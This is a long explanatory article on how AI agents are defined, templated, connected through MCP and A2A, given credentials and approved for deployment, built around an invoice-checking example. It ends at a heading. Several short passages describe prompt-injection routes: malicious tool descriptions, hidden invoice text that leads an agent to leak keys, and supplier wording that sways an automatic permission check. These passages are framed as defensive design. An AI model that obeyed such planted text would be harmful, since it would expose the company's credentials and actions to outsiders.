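# Generating and deploying AI agents from templates and pre-built components, with and without human approval

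## What it means to generate and deploy an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps, to reach a goal. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a database query, a web search or a function that sends an email. Most of an agent consists of ready-made parts: a model, written instructions, connections to other systems and permission to access them. A company can configure one much as it would other business software, often by filling in a template. Generating an agent means producing the record that specifies its parts. Deploying it means making it live, so that it can act on real systems or serve real users. People can do both by hand, and software can now do both, with or without a person's approval in between.

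In a February 2026 notice, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the US standards institute NIST says that agents can work autonomously for hours, write and debug code, manage email and calendars, and shop. It adds that their practical use is limited by how well they can interact with outside systems and internal data. Approval matters because the access that makes an agent useful, by letting it read data and change systems, also makes it less safe to launch.

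A hypothetical company buys from several hundred suppliers. Each invoice should match a purchase order, which states what the company ordered and at what price. Clerks compare the two and occasionally find an overcharge, a missing item or a duplicate bill. The company wants an agent to make these comparisons and report mismatches to the accounts department, but not to make any payments.

### Chatbots, workflows and agents

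A plain chatbot answers in text. A clerk could use one to compare an invoice with a purchase order, but would still have to find both documents, paste them in and act on the answer. Many chat products can now also search the web or open files, so the distinction between chatbots and agents has become less clear.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers, distinguishes agents from workflows by what controls the sequence of steps. In a workflow, a programmer writes code that fixes the sequence in advance, and the model carries out particular steps. In an agent, models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage".

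The invoice job could be a workflow. One call to the model extracts the order number and line items from the invoice. Ordinary code looks up the order, a second call compares the lines, and a final check confirms that the totals add up before anything goes to accounts. Anthropic calls this kind of sequence prompt chaining. It works well when invoices look the way the programmer expected. But if a supplier bills three orders on one invoice, or cites an order that the company has since cancelled and reissued, the workflow either stops or reports a mismatch that does not exist. An agent can search for the other orders or open the reissued one, then continue the comparison.

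Anthropic says this freedom brings higher costs and the potential for compounding errors. If each step of a task had a 98 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, a twenty-step task would come out right about two times in three. Real agents may do better, because they see the result of each action and can correct themselves, or worse, if an early mistake causes later ones. Anthropic advises using the simplest arrangement that works. Following that advice, the company might use a workflow for routine invoices and keep the agent for unusual ones.

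Not everyone uses the word "agent" in this sense. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate such systems, found no widely accepted definition. It quotes OpenAI's current wording, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", beside Anthropic's, which stresses the model's control over its own process. It also notes that people apply the word to systems that merely call tools, systems that pursue an objective over many steps, and systems that adapt their behaviour over time. In *Building effective agents*, a note on Anthropic's guide, the software developer Simon Willison complains that most people who use the term assume everyone else shares their definition. A firm that counts every tool-using chatbot as an agent will report far more agents than one that counts only systems working over several steps, and a rule that "all agents need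 approval" will cover different software in each.

### The loop

An agent works by repeating a short cycle, which OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes for the company's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final response or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle ends when the model returns a message with no tool call.

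Suppose an invoice charges for 40 filters at €12.40 each and cites order 4471. The prompt contains the agent's instructions, the text of the invoice and a list of available tools. The model first outputs a request to look up order 4471. The software runs the query and returns the order, which lists 40 filters at €11.90 each. The model then requests a search for amendments to the order, in case the price has changed. The search returns a price rise that takes effect next month, too late to cover this invoice. The model calls the reporting tool with a note of a €20 overcharge, and the software files the report. The run ends when the model outputs a one-line summary with no tool call. The model selected the search for amendments based on the first result, and nobody had programmed it as a fixed second step.

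The model only produces text during a run. In the documentation for its Copilot coding tool, GitHub describes the software that runs the loop as "purely mechanical" and lets the model decide when to stop. What an agent can do therefore depends on the tools and credentials its software holds, and the company can set limits in that software whatever the model produces. Anthropic's documentation for its own agent software describes hooks, which are pieces of code that can intercept, modify or block a tool call before it runs. A hook could hold every outgoing email until a clerk approves it. The clerk would then be approving a single action by a running agent, which is a separate decision from whether the agent should be running at all.

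The loop can end before the job is done. As OpenAI points out, the last message may be a question to the user rather than an answer. Developers also commonly add stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of cycles, to keep an agent that makes no progress from running up costs indefinitely.

The design of an agent's tools affects the outcome as much as its instructions do. When Anthropic built an agent to solve programming problems, its engineers spent more time on the tools than on the overall prompt. The model kept making mistakes with file paths relative to the current folder after the agent moved to another folder. The engineers changed the tool to require full paths, and the same model stopped making these mistakes.

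### Definitions, templates and instances

An agent definition is the stored record that specifies an agent's model, instructions, tools, connections and limits. A template is a partly filled agent definition that people or software complete and reuse. A template for checking invoices might contain the instructions for comparing documents but leave blank the name of the purchasing database and the address for reports. An instance is one running copy of an agent made from a definition. On a busy morning, a company might run thirty instances of its invoice agent from one definition, each checking a different invoice.

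Products use other names for the same things. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, which describes a service that hosts agents for customers, uses "agent" to mean the definition, which the customer creates once and then refers to by an identifier. A "session" is a running instance. The "environment" is a separate setting for where the session runs, whether on Anthropic's computers or the customer's own. Because these are separate, a company can run the same invoice agent in a sealed test environment one day and against its live database the next.

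It also lets a change spread quickly. Definitions in this service have versions, and according to Anthropic's *Start a session*, a new session started with only the agent's identifier uses the latest version. If someone rewrites the invoice agent's instructions on Tuesday, every such session started after that uses the new instructions, even though nobody launched a new agent. If the company approved Monday's version, it needs a further rule for deciding whether that approval still holds.

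Deployment begins when an instance can affect real systems or real users, and deployment approval is the decision to allow that. Writing a definition or running an instance on copies of old invoices in a test environment is not deployment.

### Connections to tools and to other agents

A tool connector is a component that lets an agent read from or act on an outside system, such as email or a database. If developers write a separate connector for each pair of application and system, 5 AI applications and 40 business systems need up to 200 connectors.

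The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data sources. The owner of a system builds one MCP server, which any application with an MCP client can use. For 5 applications and 40 systems, this means building 5 clients and 40 servers instead of 200 separate connectors. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and its *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) compares the standard to the USB-C plug.

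Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents, including those from different companies, find one another, exchange messages and hand over tasks. Each agent can publish an agent card that describes its abilities and how to reach it. Other agents read the card and delegate work to that agent "without a human brokering the handoff" (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026).

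A protocol client is the part of an agent's software that implements either standard. The invoice agent would use an MCP client to read the purchasing database, and could use an A2A client to ask a supplier's agent for a corrected invoice. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, explain that the requesting agent needs a stable way to assign the work and follow the result, but no access to the other agent's inner workings. As a result, a company approving the invoice agent cannot inspect everything the agent may come to rely on.

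Both standards are widely used. Model Context Protocol (2026), the blog of MCP's maintainers, reported in July 2026 that the standard's main development kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month, though automated software builds can inflate that figure and it is a poor measure of how many agents exist. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, says more than 150 organisations support that standard. The main effect on generating agents is that a connection that once took a programming project can become an entry in the agent definition, which software can write as easily as a person can.

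### The path from need to retirement

Every agent takes the same path, although some steps may last months and others a fraction of a second.

1. State the need. The accounts department asks for a comparison of each incoming invoice with its purchase order, and a report of mismatches.
2. Choose the components. Someone picks a model, a connector to the mailbox where invoices arrive and another to the purchasing database.
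3. Fill in the definition, from a template or from nothing.
4. Test. The agent works through old invoices whose errors the clerks already know. Anthropic recommends extensive testing in a sandbox, an environment closed off from live systems.
5. Approve. A person, or a rule that people set beforehand, allows the agent to go live.
6. Launch. The agent gets its real credentials and the first real invoice.
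7. Monitor. Staff or software watch what the agent does. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a log of every model call, tool call and result, from which a company can reconstruct a whole run.
8. Retire. The company stops the instances and withdraws the agent's access. An idle agent costs little, so this step is easy to forget, and a forgotten agent may keep its credentials.

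Software can do any of these steps without a person. A model can turn a manager's complaint about overcharges into a statement of need, pick connectors from a catalogue, complete the definition and write the tests. A program can check the definition against a list of permitted tools and approve it. Anthropic's hosting service can already start runs on a recurring schedule. Other software can raise an alarm when a log shows something unusual, and the agent's access can be set to expire on a given date.

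The phrase "automatic agent creation" is vague unless it specifies which step is automated. At one company, a program might draft an invoice agent, and the head of accounts might read the draft, question it and approve it before launch. At another, a clerk might write the agent's definition by hand, and the system might deploy it as soon as the clerk presses "save", with no separate approval. Both companies could call their process automatic. Many other processes fall between these two in how much human approval they require.

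### Builders, searches and sub-agents

Even with the step named, people use "automatic creation" for activities that have little in common beyond a new agent at the end.

An agent builder is a product in which people or software create agents from components, templates or a plain-language description. For example, a manager might type "check our supplier invoices against purchase orders", and the builder drafts a definition that the company may keep for years. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Managed Agents* includes a command that has Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, set up a new agent for the user. The draft is recorded before anything runs, so a reviewer has time to read it first.

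A design search starts with a task and a way to score performance on it. A program produces a candidate design, runs it on test cases, records the score and tries a variation, perhaps hundreds of times. This program may be a meta-agent, an agent that designs other agents. For the invoice job, it might try one design that reads the purchase order first and another that checks every result twice, and keep whichever finds more of the known errors. Someone still has to decide whether to deploy the chosen design. But the candidates run before that decision, during the search, so the test environment needs limits before the search starts.

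A running agent can also create sub-agents, which do part of its task and usually disappear when that part is done. For a 600-line invoice, the invoice agent might start six sub-agents, give each one 100 lines and combine their findings. Anthropic describes a simple version of this, in which a central model breaks down a task, delegates the pieces to worker models and combines the results. The central model chooses the pieces after seeing the input, so the programmer does not fix them in advance. A supplier's agent that the invoice agent contacts through A2A is not a sub-agent, because it already existed and another company controls it.

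Human review is least practical for sub-agents. The six that split the long invoice may be finished within minutes, and having a person approve each one would slow down work the company wanted to speed up. In practice, the company has to decide when it approves the invoice agent whether that agent may create others and what access it may pass on to them.

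## The parts of an agent and how a template joins them

The agent definition contains most of what a company approves when it approves an agent, including whether the agent may create others. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosting service, a definition can be a single text file. The file below is the complete definition of the invoice agent, except that words in capitals replace the web addresses of two MCP servers.

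```yaml
---
name: Invoice checker
model: claude-opus-5-5
mcp_servers:
  - type: url
    name: mailbox
    url: MAILBOX-SERVER-ADDRESS
  - type: url
    name: purchasing
    url: PURCHASING-SERVER-ADDRESS
tools:
  - type: mcp_toolset
    mcp_server_name: mailbox
    default_config:
      enabled: false
    configs:
      - name: read_invoice
        enabled: true
        permission_policy: {type: always_allow}
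  - type: mcp_toolset
    mcp_server_name: purchasing
    default_config:
      enabled: false
    configs:
      - name: get_order
        enabled: true
        permission_policy: {type: always_allow}
      - name: find_amendments
        enabled: true
        permission_policy: {type: always_allow}
      - name: report_mismatch
        enabled: true
        permission_policy: {type: always_ask}
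metadata:
  owner: accounts-payable
---

You check supplier invoices. Compare each invoice, line by line,
with the purchase order it cites. Look for amendments before you
call a price wrong. Report every mismatch and give both figures.
```

The lines between the two rows of dashes are settings. The text below them is the system prompt, the instructions the model receives in every run.

### Field by field

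Anthropic's *Define your agent* lists nine fields in the format, and only `name` and `model` are required. The name is a label for people to read. The `model` field selects the language model that reads the prompt and chooses the actions. It can also set the model's speed and effort level, or require the model to run in the United States, which matters to companies with rules about where their data may go.

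The system prompt applies to every run, while the job for a single run, such as "check invoice 8812", goes in a user message. The prompt guides the model but cannot block anything. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*, a guide to the machines agents run on, warns that "Model behavior is not a security control." If the agent had a working payment tool and the prompt forbade payments, the company would be relying on the model to obey.

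The `mcp_servers` and `tools` fields set firmer limits. `mcp_servers` gives the names and addresses of up to 20 outside systems that the agent may connect to. `tools` determines which functions of those systems the agent may use. Each server needs a matching entry under `tools`, and according to Anthropic's *MCP connector*, the service rejects a definition that lacks one.

In the invoice definition, `enabled: false` turns off every tool that a server offers, and the lines under `configs` turn four back on by name. These let the agent read an invoice, look up an order, search for amendments and report a mismatch. The purchasing server might also have tools for editing an order or releasing a payment, but the agent cannot call them. It also cannot call tools that the server's owner adds later, because they start out disabled.

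The `permission_policy` lines set whether a tool call needs a person's confirmation. A tool set to `always_allow` runs at once, but a call to one set to `always_ask` pauses the run until someone answers, however long that takes. The invoice agent can therefore read invoices and orders without confirmation, but a clerk confirms each report before it goes to accounts.

Under another policy, `auto`, Anthropic's service judges each call and then runs it, refuses it or pauses for approval. According to Anthropic's *Permission policies*, the service treats the user's messages, but not tool results, as evidence of what the user wants. Under `auto`, the invoice agent should therefore fetch each invoice with `read_invoice`, because if the company's software pasted invoices into user messages, a supplier's wording could help a risky call go through.

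If a template omits a tool's permission setting, a default applies. Tools from MCP servers default to `always_ask`, so that a tool newly added to a server does not run without approval. Anthropic's built-in tools, which can run shell commands and edit files, default to `always_allow`. Adding the built-in set takes one line, which would let the invoice agent run shell commands without anyone's approval.

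The remaining fields matter less in this example. `metadata` holds whatever labels the company chooses, and here it records which department the security team should call. `description` explains the agent's purpose to people. `skills` attaches files of specialist guidance, such as the company's rules on rounding and part deliveries, which the model can load when a task needs them. `multiagent` lets the agent hand work to other agents, but the invoice definition omits it. AOrchestra, a system for creating sub-agents, describes any agent with a shorter list: instruction, context, tools and model.

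### Versions and overrides

The definition's version number starts at 1 and goes up whenever the configuration changes. A reviewer can therefore approve version 3 and later check the history for any changes made since.

An update that includes an agent's `tools` list replaces the whole list, so a developer who sends only one new tool deletes the others. If two people edit the same field of an agent at once, the later update replaces the earlier one without an error, unless it specifies the version it started from. In that case, the service rejects the update if someone else has changed the agent since that version.

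Whoever starts a run can override the model, system prompt, tools, MCP servers and skills for that run alone. The definition keeps the same version number, even though the agent that runs may have different instructions and more tools. Approving a version therefore controls what runs only if the company also limits who can use overrides.

### Environments and sessions

Anthropic describes where an agent runs in a separate record called the environment, which sets the installed software packages and the network rules. Each session gets its own container, an isolated Linux system, so two sessions checking different invoices at the same time do not share files.

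In an environment's `limited` network mode, the container can reach only the hosts on a list, and an empty list means no hosts. In `unrestricted` mode, it can reach any internet host outside a general safety blocklist. The invoice agent needs `limited` mode with an extra setting that allows access to the MCP servers in its definition. The session won't start unless that setting is on or the list includes the servers' hosts. Permission to install packages also lets the container reach GitHub and other code-hosting sites, and Anthropic can change the list of those sites.

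According to Anthropic's *Create Session*, a session keeps a snapshot of the definition as it was when the session was created. If someone removes the `report_mismatch` tool from the definition at noon, a session created at eleven can still use that tool.

Anthropic's engineers separated these records partly because of problems with older designs, in which agent software often ran in the same container as the files it worked on. Model-written code then shared a container with the company's passwords, and if the container failed, the whole run failed. In Managed Agents, the software that calls the model runs outside the container and writes a log that survives a crash. The model can also start work before the container is ready. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the wait for the first output by about 60 per cent in the median case and by over 90 per cent in the slowest cases.

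The separation also creates a gap in the records, because environments have no version numbers. If an administrator switches an environment from `limited` to `unrestricted`, any agent that uses it and has a command line can now send files almost anywhere, but the agent's version number stays the same. A review that covers only the agent's definition would miss the change. Anthropic advises customers who often change an environment to keep their own log of the changes.

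### Google's inline and saved agents

Google's *Building Managed Agents* describes a preview service in which every custom agent extends a base agent called Antigravity. A developer can send the instructions, tools and files in the same request that starts the run, without registering anything first. Once the configuration works, the developer can save it under an identifier such as `data-analyst` and use that name to start later runs.

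An inline agent has no stored definition. Its configuration first reaches Google at launch, so nobody can approve it in advance by reading a record. A company that wants a check must build one into its own software, which could compare each request with a list of permitted tools before passing it on.

A saved agent's definition has a field for its environment, so a reviewer can see the instructions and the network rules together. But that field can also point to an existing machine. A developer can have the base agent install packages and create files, then save the resulting environment as the starting point for a new agent. The new agent's definition then refers to the environment only by its identifier, and a reviewer would have to inspect the machine to find out what is on it.

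Google and Anthropic also differ on version history. Google does not yet offer versions or a way to roll back, and a change to the configuration takes effect on the next run. A developer who leaves Google's `tools` field blank gets an agent that can run code, search the web and read web pages, which is more access than a short list of tools would give.

### How a tool becomes usable

Before the model can call any tools through the line `mcp_server_name: purchasing`, the software that runs the agent's loop has to connect to the server and get a list of the tools it offers. The Model Context Protocol specification calls this software the host, and the host creates a separate MCP client for each server. For the invoice agent, the process goes as follows.

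1. The host reads the definition and creates one client for the mailbox and another for the purchasing server.
2. Each client asks its server for a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts.
3. The host removes the disabled tools and puts the other entries into the model's context, the text that the model reads before each output.
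4. The model outputs a call. To look up an order, it writes the tool's name, `get_order`, and the input, order number 4471.
5. The host checks the permission policy. If the policy allows the call, the client sends it to the purchasing server.
6. The server checks the request, queries its database and returns the order through the client, and the loop continues.

The purchasing server's entry for one tool might look like this:

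```json
{
  "name": "get_order",
  "description": "Return the lines, prices and status of a purchase order.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"order_number": {"type": "string"}},
    "required": ["order_number"]
  }
}
```

Connecting a client to a server became simpler in July 2026. Before then, the two opened with a handshake that set up a session. In the current version of the standard, each request carries the protocol version and the client's identity and abilities, and asking about the server's abilities first is optional, according to Model Context Protocol's release announcement. Any copy of a server can now answer any request, which makes large services easier to run.

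The model selects tools largely by their descriptions, which the server's owner writes. A vague description can lead the model to choose the wrong tool, and a malicious one can contain instructions to the model. Servers can also attach annotations that describe how a tool behaves. The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

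The list of tools can change while the agent is in use, and it can depend on the caller's credentials. A server may offer only read tools to a caller with read-only access and add editing tools for one with wider rights. A reviewer who tests the invoice agent with a restricted account may therefore see fewer tools than the live agent will. The `enabled: false` lines protect against this by keeping any unnamed tool switched off, whichever account the agent uses.

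Tool calls can fail in two ways. A request for a tool that does not exist produces a protocol error, which a model can rarely fix. If the tool exists but the input is invalid, such as an order number in the wrong format, the server returns an explanation that the model can act on, perhaps by correcting the number and trying again. A server can also respond with a request for more information, such as a user's confirmation, and the client then repeats the call with that information attached.

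A server receives only what the client sends it, so the purchasing server gets the order number but not the invoice or the rest of the conversation, which stay with the host. The specification also says that a person "should" always be able to refuse a tool call. It does not require this and leaves the design to the host, so an application can follow the standard and still run every call without asking anyone.

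### How an agent hands a task to another agent

Suppose the invoice agent confirms the €20 overcharge, and the company wants the supplier's agent to issue a corrected invoice. The invoice agent would send this request over A2A. None of the nine fields in Anthropic's format is for A2A connections, so the company would have to supply the A2A client, for example as a custom tool that runs in its application. Anthropic's permission policies do not cover custom tools, so the company's application would decide whether each request goes out.

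The exchange starts with the supplier's agent card, a data file that the supplier usually publishes at a standard location on its website.

1. The client downloads the card. It gives the agent's name, its skills, the address for requests and the type of login the agent accepts.
2. The client gets credentials of that type. This happens outside A2A, perhaps when the supplier issues the company a key.
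3. The client sends a message that identifies the invoice, states the correct price and asks for a new invoice.
4. The supplier's agent either answers directly or opens a task and returns an identifier for it.
5. The client follows the task by asking for its status, keeping a connection open or waiting for a notification. If the supplier's agent needs to know which order the invoice belongs to, it marks the task as waiting for input, and the client replies under the same identifier.
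6. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. If it succeeds, the client receives the corrected invoice as the task's output.

A tool call through MCP has fixed inputs, and the result usually comes back within seconds. An A2A task can take days, and the supplier's agent decides how to carry it out. The supplier also writes the card that describes its agent, and a digital signature can prove who published the card but not that the description is accurate. The company can only limit what its agent sends and check what comes back.

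### Where the credentials sit

The invoice definition gives the purchasing server's address but no password. In Anthropic's service, the password or access token is kept in a vault, which stores one end user's credentials, and whoever starts a session names the vaults the session may use. Developers can therefore share and reuse a definition without sharing secrets. OpenAI's service for agents works the same way, and each credential belongs to one server address.

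When the agent connects to the purchasing server, Anthropic's software looks in the vault for a credential registered to the server's address and adds it to the request. The model never handles the credential. If the vault has no match, the software tries to connect without a credential, which fails if the server requires one.

Command-line programs need a different method because they normally read a key from the machine they run on. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a container that holds a meaningless placeholder string instead of the key. When a program sends a request to an approved host, software at the edge of the network replaces the placeholder with the real key. If text hidden in an invoice caused the agent to post its keys on a public website, the agent could post only the placeholder.

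This does not work with every program. Some use the key to calculate a signature inside the container, and a signature calculated from the placeholder is invalid. Others exchange the key for a temporary token, which comes back into the container in readable form. Anthropic advises customers to make such exchanges themselves and store the resulting token in the vault.

A vault hides the key from the agent, but the agent can still use whatever access the key provides. If the purchasing account behind `get_order` can access every department's orders, so can the invoice agent, regardless of its prompt. Least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the access its task needs, applies to the account as well as to the tool list. An agent definition that is safe with a clerk's vault can have too much access with the finance director's.

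Deleting a credential from a vault can also cut off access faster than changing an agent's definition. A session keeps the tools it started with, and archiving an agent permanently prevents new sessions but lets existing ones continue. The service rechecks credentials periodically during a run, so if the company deletes the purchasing credential, sessions already under way lose it without a restart.

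In an example in Google's documentation, the developer instead writes a GitHub token into the network rules of a saved agent, and the service adds the token to requests that go to GitHub. The token is then part of the configuration that creates the agent, so someone who reuses that configuration for a second agent gives it the same token unless they replace it.

### Fixed and blank fields in a template

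To turn the invoice definition into a template, its author decides which lines to keep and which to leave blank. A subsidiary that wants its own invoice agent will have a different mailbox, purchasing server and owner, so these become blanks. The list of tools, the permission policies and most of the prompt can stay the same. The author might also add a blank to the prompt for the smallest price difference worth reporting.

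The division can reduce the work of each later review, because the reviewer of a completed template can concentrate on the blanks if a security team has already approved the fixed lines. But a blank that looks harmless, such as the server address, may carry much of the risk. The template fixes the name `get_order`, but the server's owner decides what `get_order` does, so a wrong address would connect the agent to a different tool with the same name. In a plain text file, nothing stops a user from editing the "fixed" lines too, unless other software compares the result with the original.

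Oracle's *Create AI Agents Using Preconfigured Agent Team Templates* describes the templates in Oracle's AI Agent Studio for agent teams, which are groups of agents that come with their tools. The person filling in a template selects the product area, the provider of the language model and the job roles of the employees who may use the team. Other fields set how many times an agent may interact with its tools and what structure its output must have. The choice of job roles does not determine what data the agents can reach.

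Oracle offers two ways to set up a team from a template. "Use Template" leads the user step by step through the settings of each part of the team. "Copy Template" adds a suffix to each part's name to distinguish it from the original, and opens the whole team in an editor. Either way, the user can change the agents and tools, but Oracle recommends leaving their basic functions alone because changes might harm performance. The user then tests the team if needed and publishes it.

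### Copying a template or keeping a reference to it

By Oracle's description, its two routes differ only in how the user fills in the new team, although their names suggest that one copies the template and the other stays connected to it. Oracle's instructions do not specify whether a later change to the template affects teams already made from it, and a company should find that out before making many teams this way.

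Suppose twelve subsidiaries each create an invoice agent from one template, and a clerk then discovers that the prompt doesn't cover credit notes, the documents suppliers use to cancel part of a bill. If each agent has its own copy of the prompt, someone has to find and correct all twelve, and may miss one. If the agents all refer to the template, correcting it once corrects all twelve, but a mistake in the template also affects all twelve.

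A fixed reference partly avoids both problems. Each agent uses one version of the template until its owner chooses a newer one. The owner can test the change first, but an owner who never updates keeps any flaws in the old version.

Products mix these methods, sometimes within one agent. According to Anthropic, whoever starts a session in its service can choose a fixed version of an agent instead of the latest. An agent that hands work to other agents refers to fixed versions of them. If its developer lists a helper agent without a version number, the service records the newest version at that time and keeps using it after the helper changes. Docker, which makes software for running containers, lets developers describe an MCP server once in a configuration file and refer to it by name from several agents. Changing the server's address in that file changes it for every agent that uses the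 name.

Even a full copy of the invoice definition depends on parts the company cannot freeze. It names the purchasing server by address, and the server's owner can rewrite the description of `get_order` or change what the tool does while the definition stays at version 3. The company could save the server's list of tools and descriptions at approval, compare it with the current list before each run, and hold the run if they differ. This check would miss a change to a tool's code if the description stayed the same.

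## Building an agent from a plain-language description

To fill in a template, a person has to know which mailbox, server and owner to enter. Some agent builders accept a plain-language description instead, and a language model writes the whole definition from it. This is quicker, and people who have never seen a configuration file can do it, but the model has to supply whatever the description leaves out.

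### From request to definition

Suppose the head of accounts types, "Check our supplier invoices against purchase orders and tell us if anything is wrong." Products differ in the details, but they turn a request like this into an agent roughly as follows.

1. Interpret the goal. The model turns the request into requirements: read each invoice, find the order it cites, compare the two and report mismatches.
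2. Pick a template. If the builder has a library, the model looks for the closest match, perhaps one for accounts payable.
3. Select connectors. The model searches a catalogue for tools that meet each requirement. Some builders can also write a missing tool.
4. Write the instructions. The model drafts a system prompt that fits the requirements and the chosen tools.
5. Generate test cases. The model invents invoices and orders, along with the result the agent should reach for each.
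6. Present a draft or launch. The builder shows the definition to the user, or makes the agent live at once.

*Youtu-Agent* (2025) describes an open-source framework that interprets a request, finds or writes the tools, drafts the agent's prompt and assembles its definition file. In workflow mode, these stages run in a fixed order. In meta-agent mode, an "architect" agent decides as it goes whether to search the tool library, write a new tool, question the user or assemble the file.

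In one example, a user asked for an agent that would summarise the day's trending papers on multi-agent systems and download them. The architect agent found a download tool in the library but nothing that could fetch the daily list. A sub-agent looked up the technical documentation on the web and wrote the missing tool in Python, and the architect agent added it to the new agent's definition.

The framework's developers tested both modes on 80 task descriptions they compiled themselves. The workflow mode produced a valid definition for all 80 and the meta-agent mode for 79. But when the developers ran the agents, only 52 from the workflow mode and 55 from the meta-agent mode completed their tasks. A difference of three tasks is too small to favour either mode. More importantly, about a third of the agents failed even though nearly all had a valid definition. The test dates from December 2025,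 and newer models may do better.

### Where the model guesses

The head of accounts wrote 14 words, so the model has a lot to fill in. It can guess wrongly at any step.

| Step | What the request leaves out | A plausible guess | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret the goal | What counts as "wrong" | Wrong prices and quantities | The agent ignores duplicate bills |
| Pick a template | Whether the agent may pay invoices | The standard accounts-payable template | The definition includes a payment tool |
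| Select connectors | Where invoices arrive | The shared accounts mailbox | The agent misses invoices sent to individual buyers |
| Write the instructions | The smallest difference worth reporting | €5 | A supplier can overcharge by €4 on every invoice |
| Generate test cases | What real invoices look like | One order per invoice | No test covers an invoice for three orders |
| Launch | When the agent should run | Every Monday | Accounts pays some invoices before the check |

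A reviewer can spot the €5 limit because it appears in the prompt, but the missing check for duplicates is harder to notice because every line of the draft may look sensible.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that models often meet requirements the prompt doesn't mention, but inconsistently. It collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, left some out of each prompt and checked the outputs automatically. When a newer version of a model replaced the old one, performance was more likely to get worse on the omitted requirements than on the stated ones. An invoice agent might therefore catch duplicates in May without being told to, then stop in June after a model update, even though nobody has changed its prompt.

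Writing everything down helps only partly. In the same experiment, the models performed worse when all the requirements were in one prompt, because they had trouble following long, complex instructions. This is a reason to set firm limits in the tool list and permission settings, and to keep the prompt for matters that need judgement.

A builder can also ask the user questions. Models have tended to do this too rarely. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an earlier study of conversation logs in which people were 15 times more likely than models to ask follow-up questions. That study covers older models in ordinary chats, and a builder's developers can instruct its model to ask more. Youtu-Agent's architect agent has a tool for asking questions. For the invoice agent, it would be worth asking the head of accounts what should happen if an invoice has no order number, but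 not what to name the agent.

Users can prevent some guesses by describing the job more fully. OpenAI's *Workspace agents* (2026), a guide to the company's plain-language builder, recommends stating the objective, what starts the work, the steps, the tools, and when the agent must stop or get approval. It also recommends testing the draft agent on both simple requests and messy ones with missing details.

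### Tests written by a model

Software can write those messy requests too. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) starts with an agent's prompt, tools and field of work. A model then writes requests that users might make, from routine to unusual, and leaves details out of some to test whether the agent asks for them or makes a reasonable inference. The model also writes simulated responses for each tool, the sequence of tool calls the agent should make, and criteria for a good answer. The invoice agent could go through such a test without touching the real purchasing database.

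Generated tests can also contain guesses. *SpecOps* (2026) describes a system in which one agent drafts a test and another checks it. In one example, the first agent wrote a test that told an email assistant to reply with third-quarter projections. The second agent found that the projections did not exist, so the assistant would have failed even if it worked correctly.

This kind of check will not catch an assumption that the test shares with the agent. If the builder's draft ignores differences under €5 and the tests are based on the same draft, an agent that fails to report a €4 overcharge will pass. Old invoices with errors the clerks already know about are a better test for such assumptions, because the right answers do not come from the draft.

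### OpenAI's visual Agent Builder

OpenAI first had developers build agents by drawing a diagram, and later moved towards plain-language descriptions. *Introducing AgentKit* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a set of tools that included Agent Builder, a visual editor released in beta on 6 October 2025. Developers started with a blank canvas or a template and dragged blocks, called nodes, into a diagram. One node might hold an agent with its own instructions and tools, another an if/else condition, and a third a check for personal data. The connections between nodes fixed the possible paths through the diagram, so the result was often a workflow with agents at some of its steps.

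Ramp, an early customer, said it built a purchasing agent in a few hours and had it live in two sprints, the short work periods software teams use, rather than two quarters. This endorsement comes from OpenAI's own launch announcement, but it suggests why companies liked the canvas. Ramp also said the diagram kept its product, legal and engineering staff "on the same page".

One type of node paused the workflow for a person's approval. The launch screenshot labels it "User approval", and OpenAI's *Node reference* calls it "Human approval". In OpenAI's example, an agent drafts an email, and the workflow continues to Gmail only if the user agrees to send it. A company could have put the same node between its invoice check and the report to accounts. A person would then have had to approve each report, but the node would not have required anyone to approve the workflow's launch.

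On 3 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Agent Builder and Evals, its product for testing model outputs. Infobae's *OpenAI cerrará el 30 de noviembre Agent Builder* (2026) reports that the announcement also covered the reusable prompts that customers had stored with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Migrate from Agent Builder* confirms that the shutdown took place on 30 November 2026. This was less than 14 months after Agent Builder launched.

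OpenAI gave customers two main options. They could continue with the Agents SDK, a code library for developers who run agents in their own applications, or recreate their workflows as Workspace Agents, which users build by describing them in ChatGPT. Customers who had relied on OpenAI to host the server behind a chat window now had to host it themselves. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer with several clients wrote that this made the tool "economically unviable". Another replied that the same server code could work for every client, with each client's settings stored as data.

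Before the shutdown, customers could export a workflow as Python or TypeScript code. OpenAI warned that the export did not convert the diagram itself or guarantee that everything would behave as before. Developer Suraj Khaitan, whom Infobae cites, says customers also have to set up credentials and connectors again and repeat their tests.

To turn the exported code into a workspace agent, a user pastes it into the builder's chat and asks for help converting it. The model then has to interpret the code as part of a plain-language request. OpenAI cautions that a workflow with "strong determinism at its core" may not convert faithfully.

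Suppose the diagram of the company's invoice workflow in Agent Builder made every run check the totals before sending a report. After the conversion, that check may be a sentence in the agent's instructions, which the model will usually follow but can skip. OpenAI advises users to run representative inputs from the original workflow through the new agent and compare the results. To test whether the new agent still checks the totals, the company would need to include some invoices with wrong totals.

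### Creating and sharing a workspace agent

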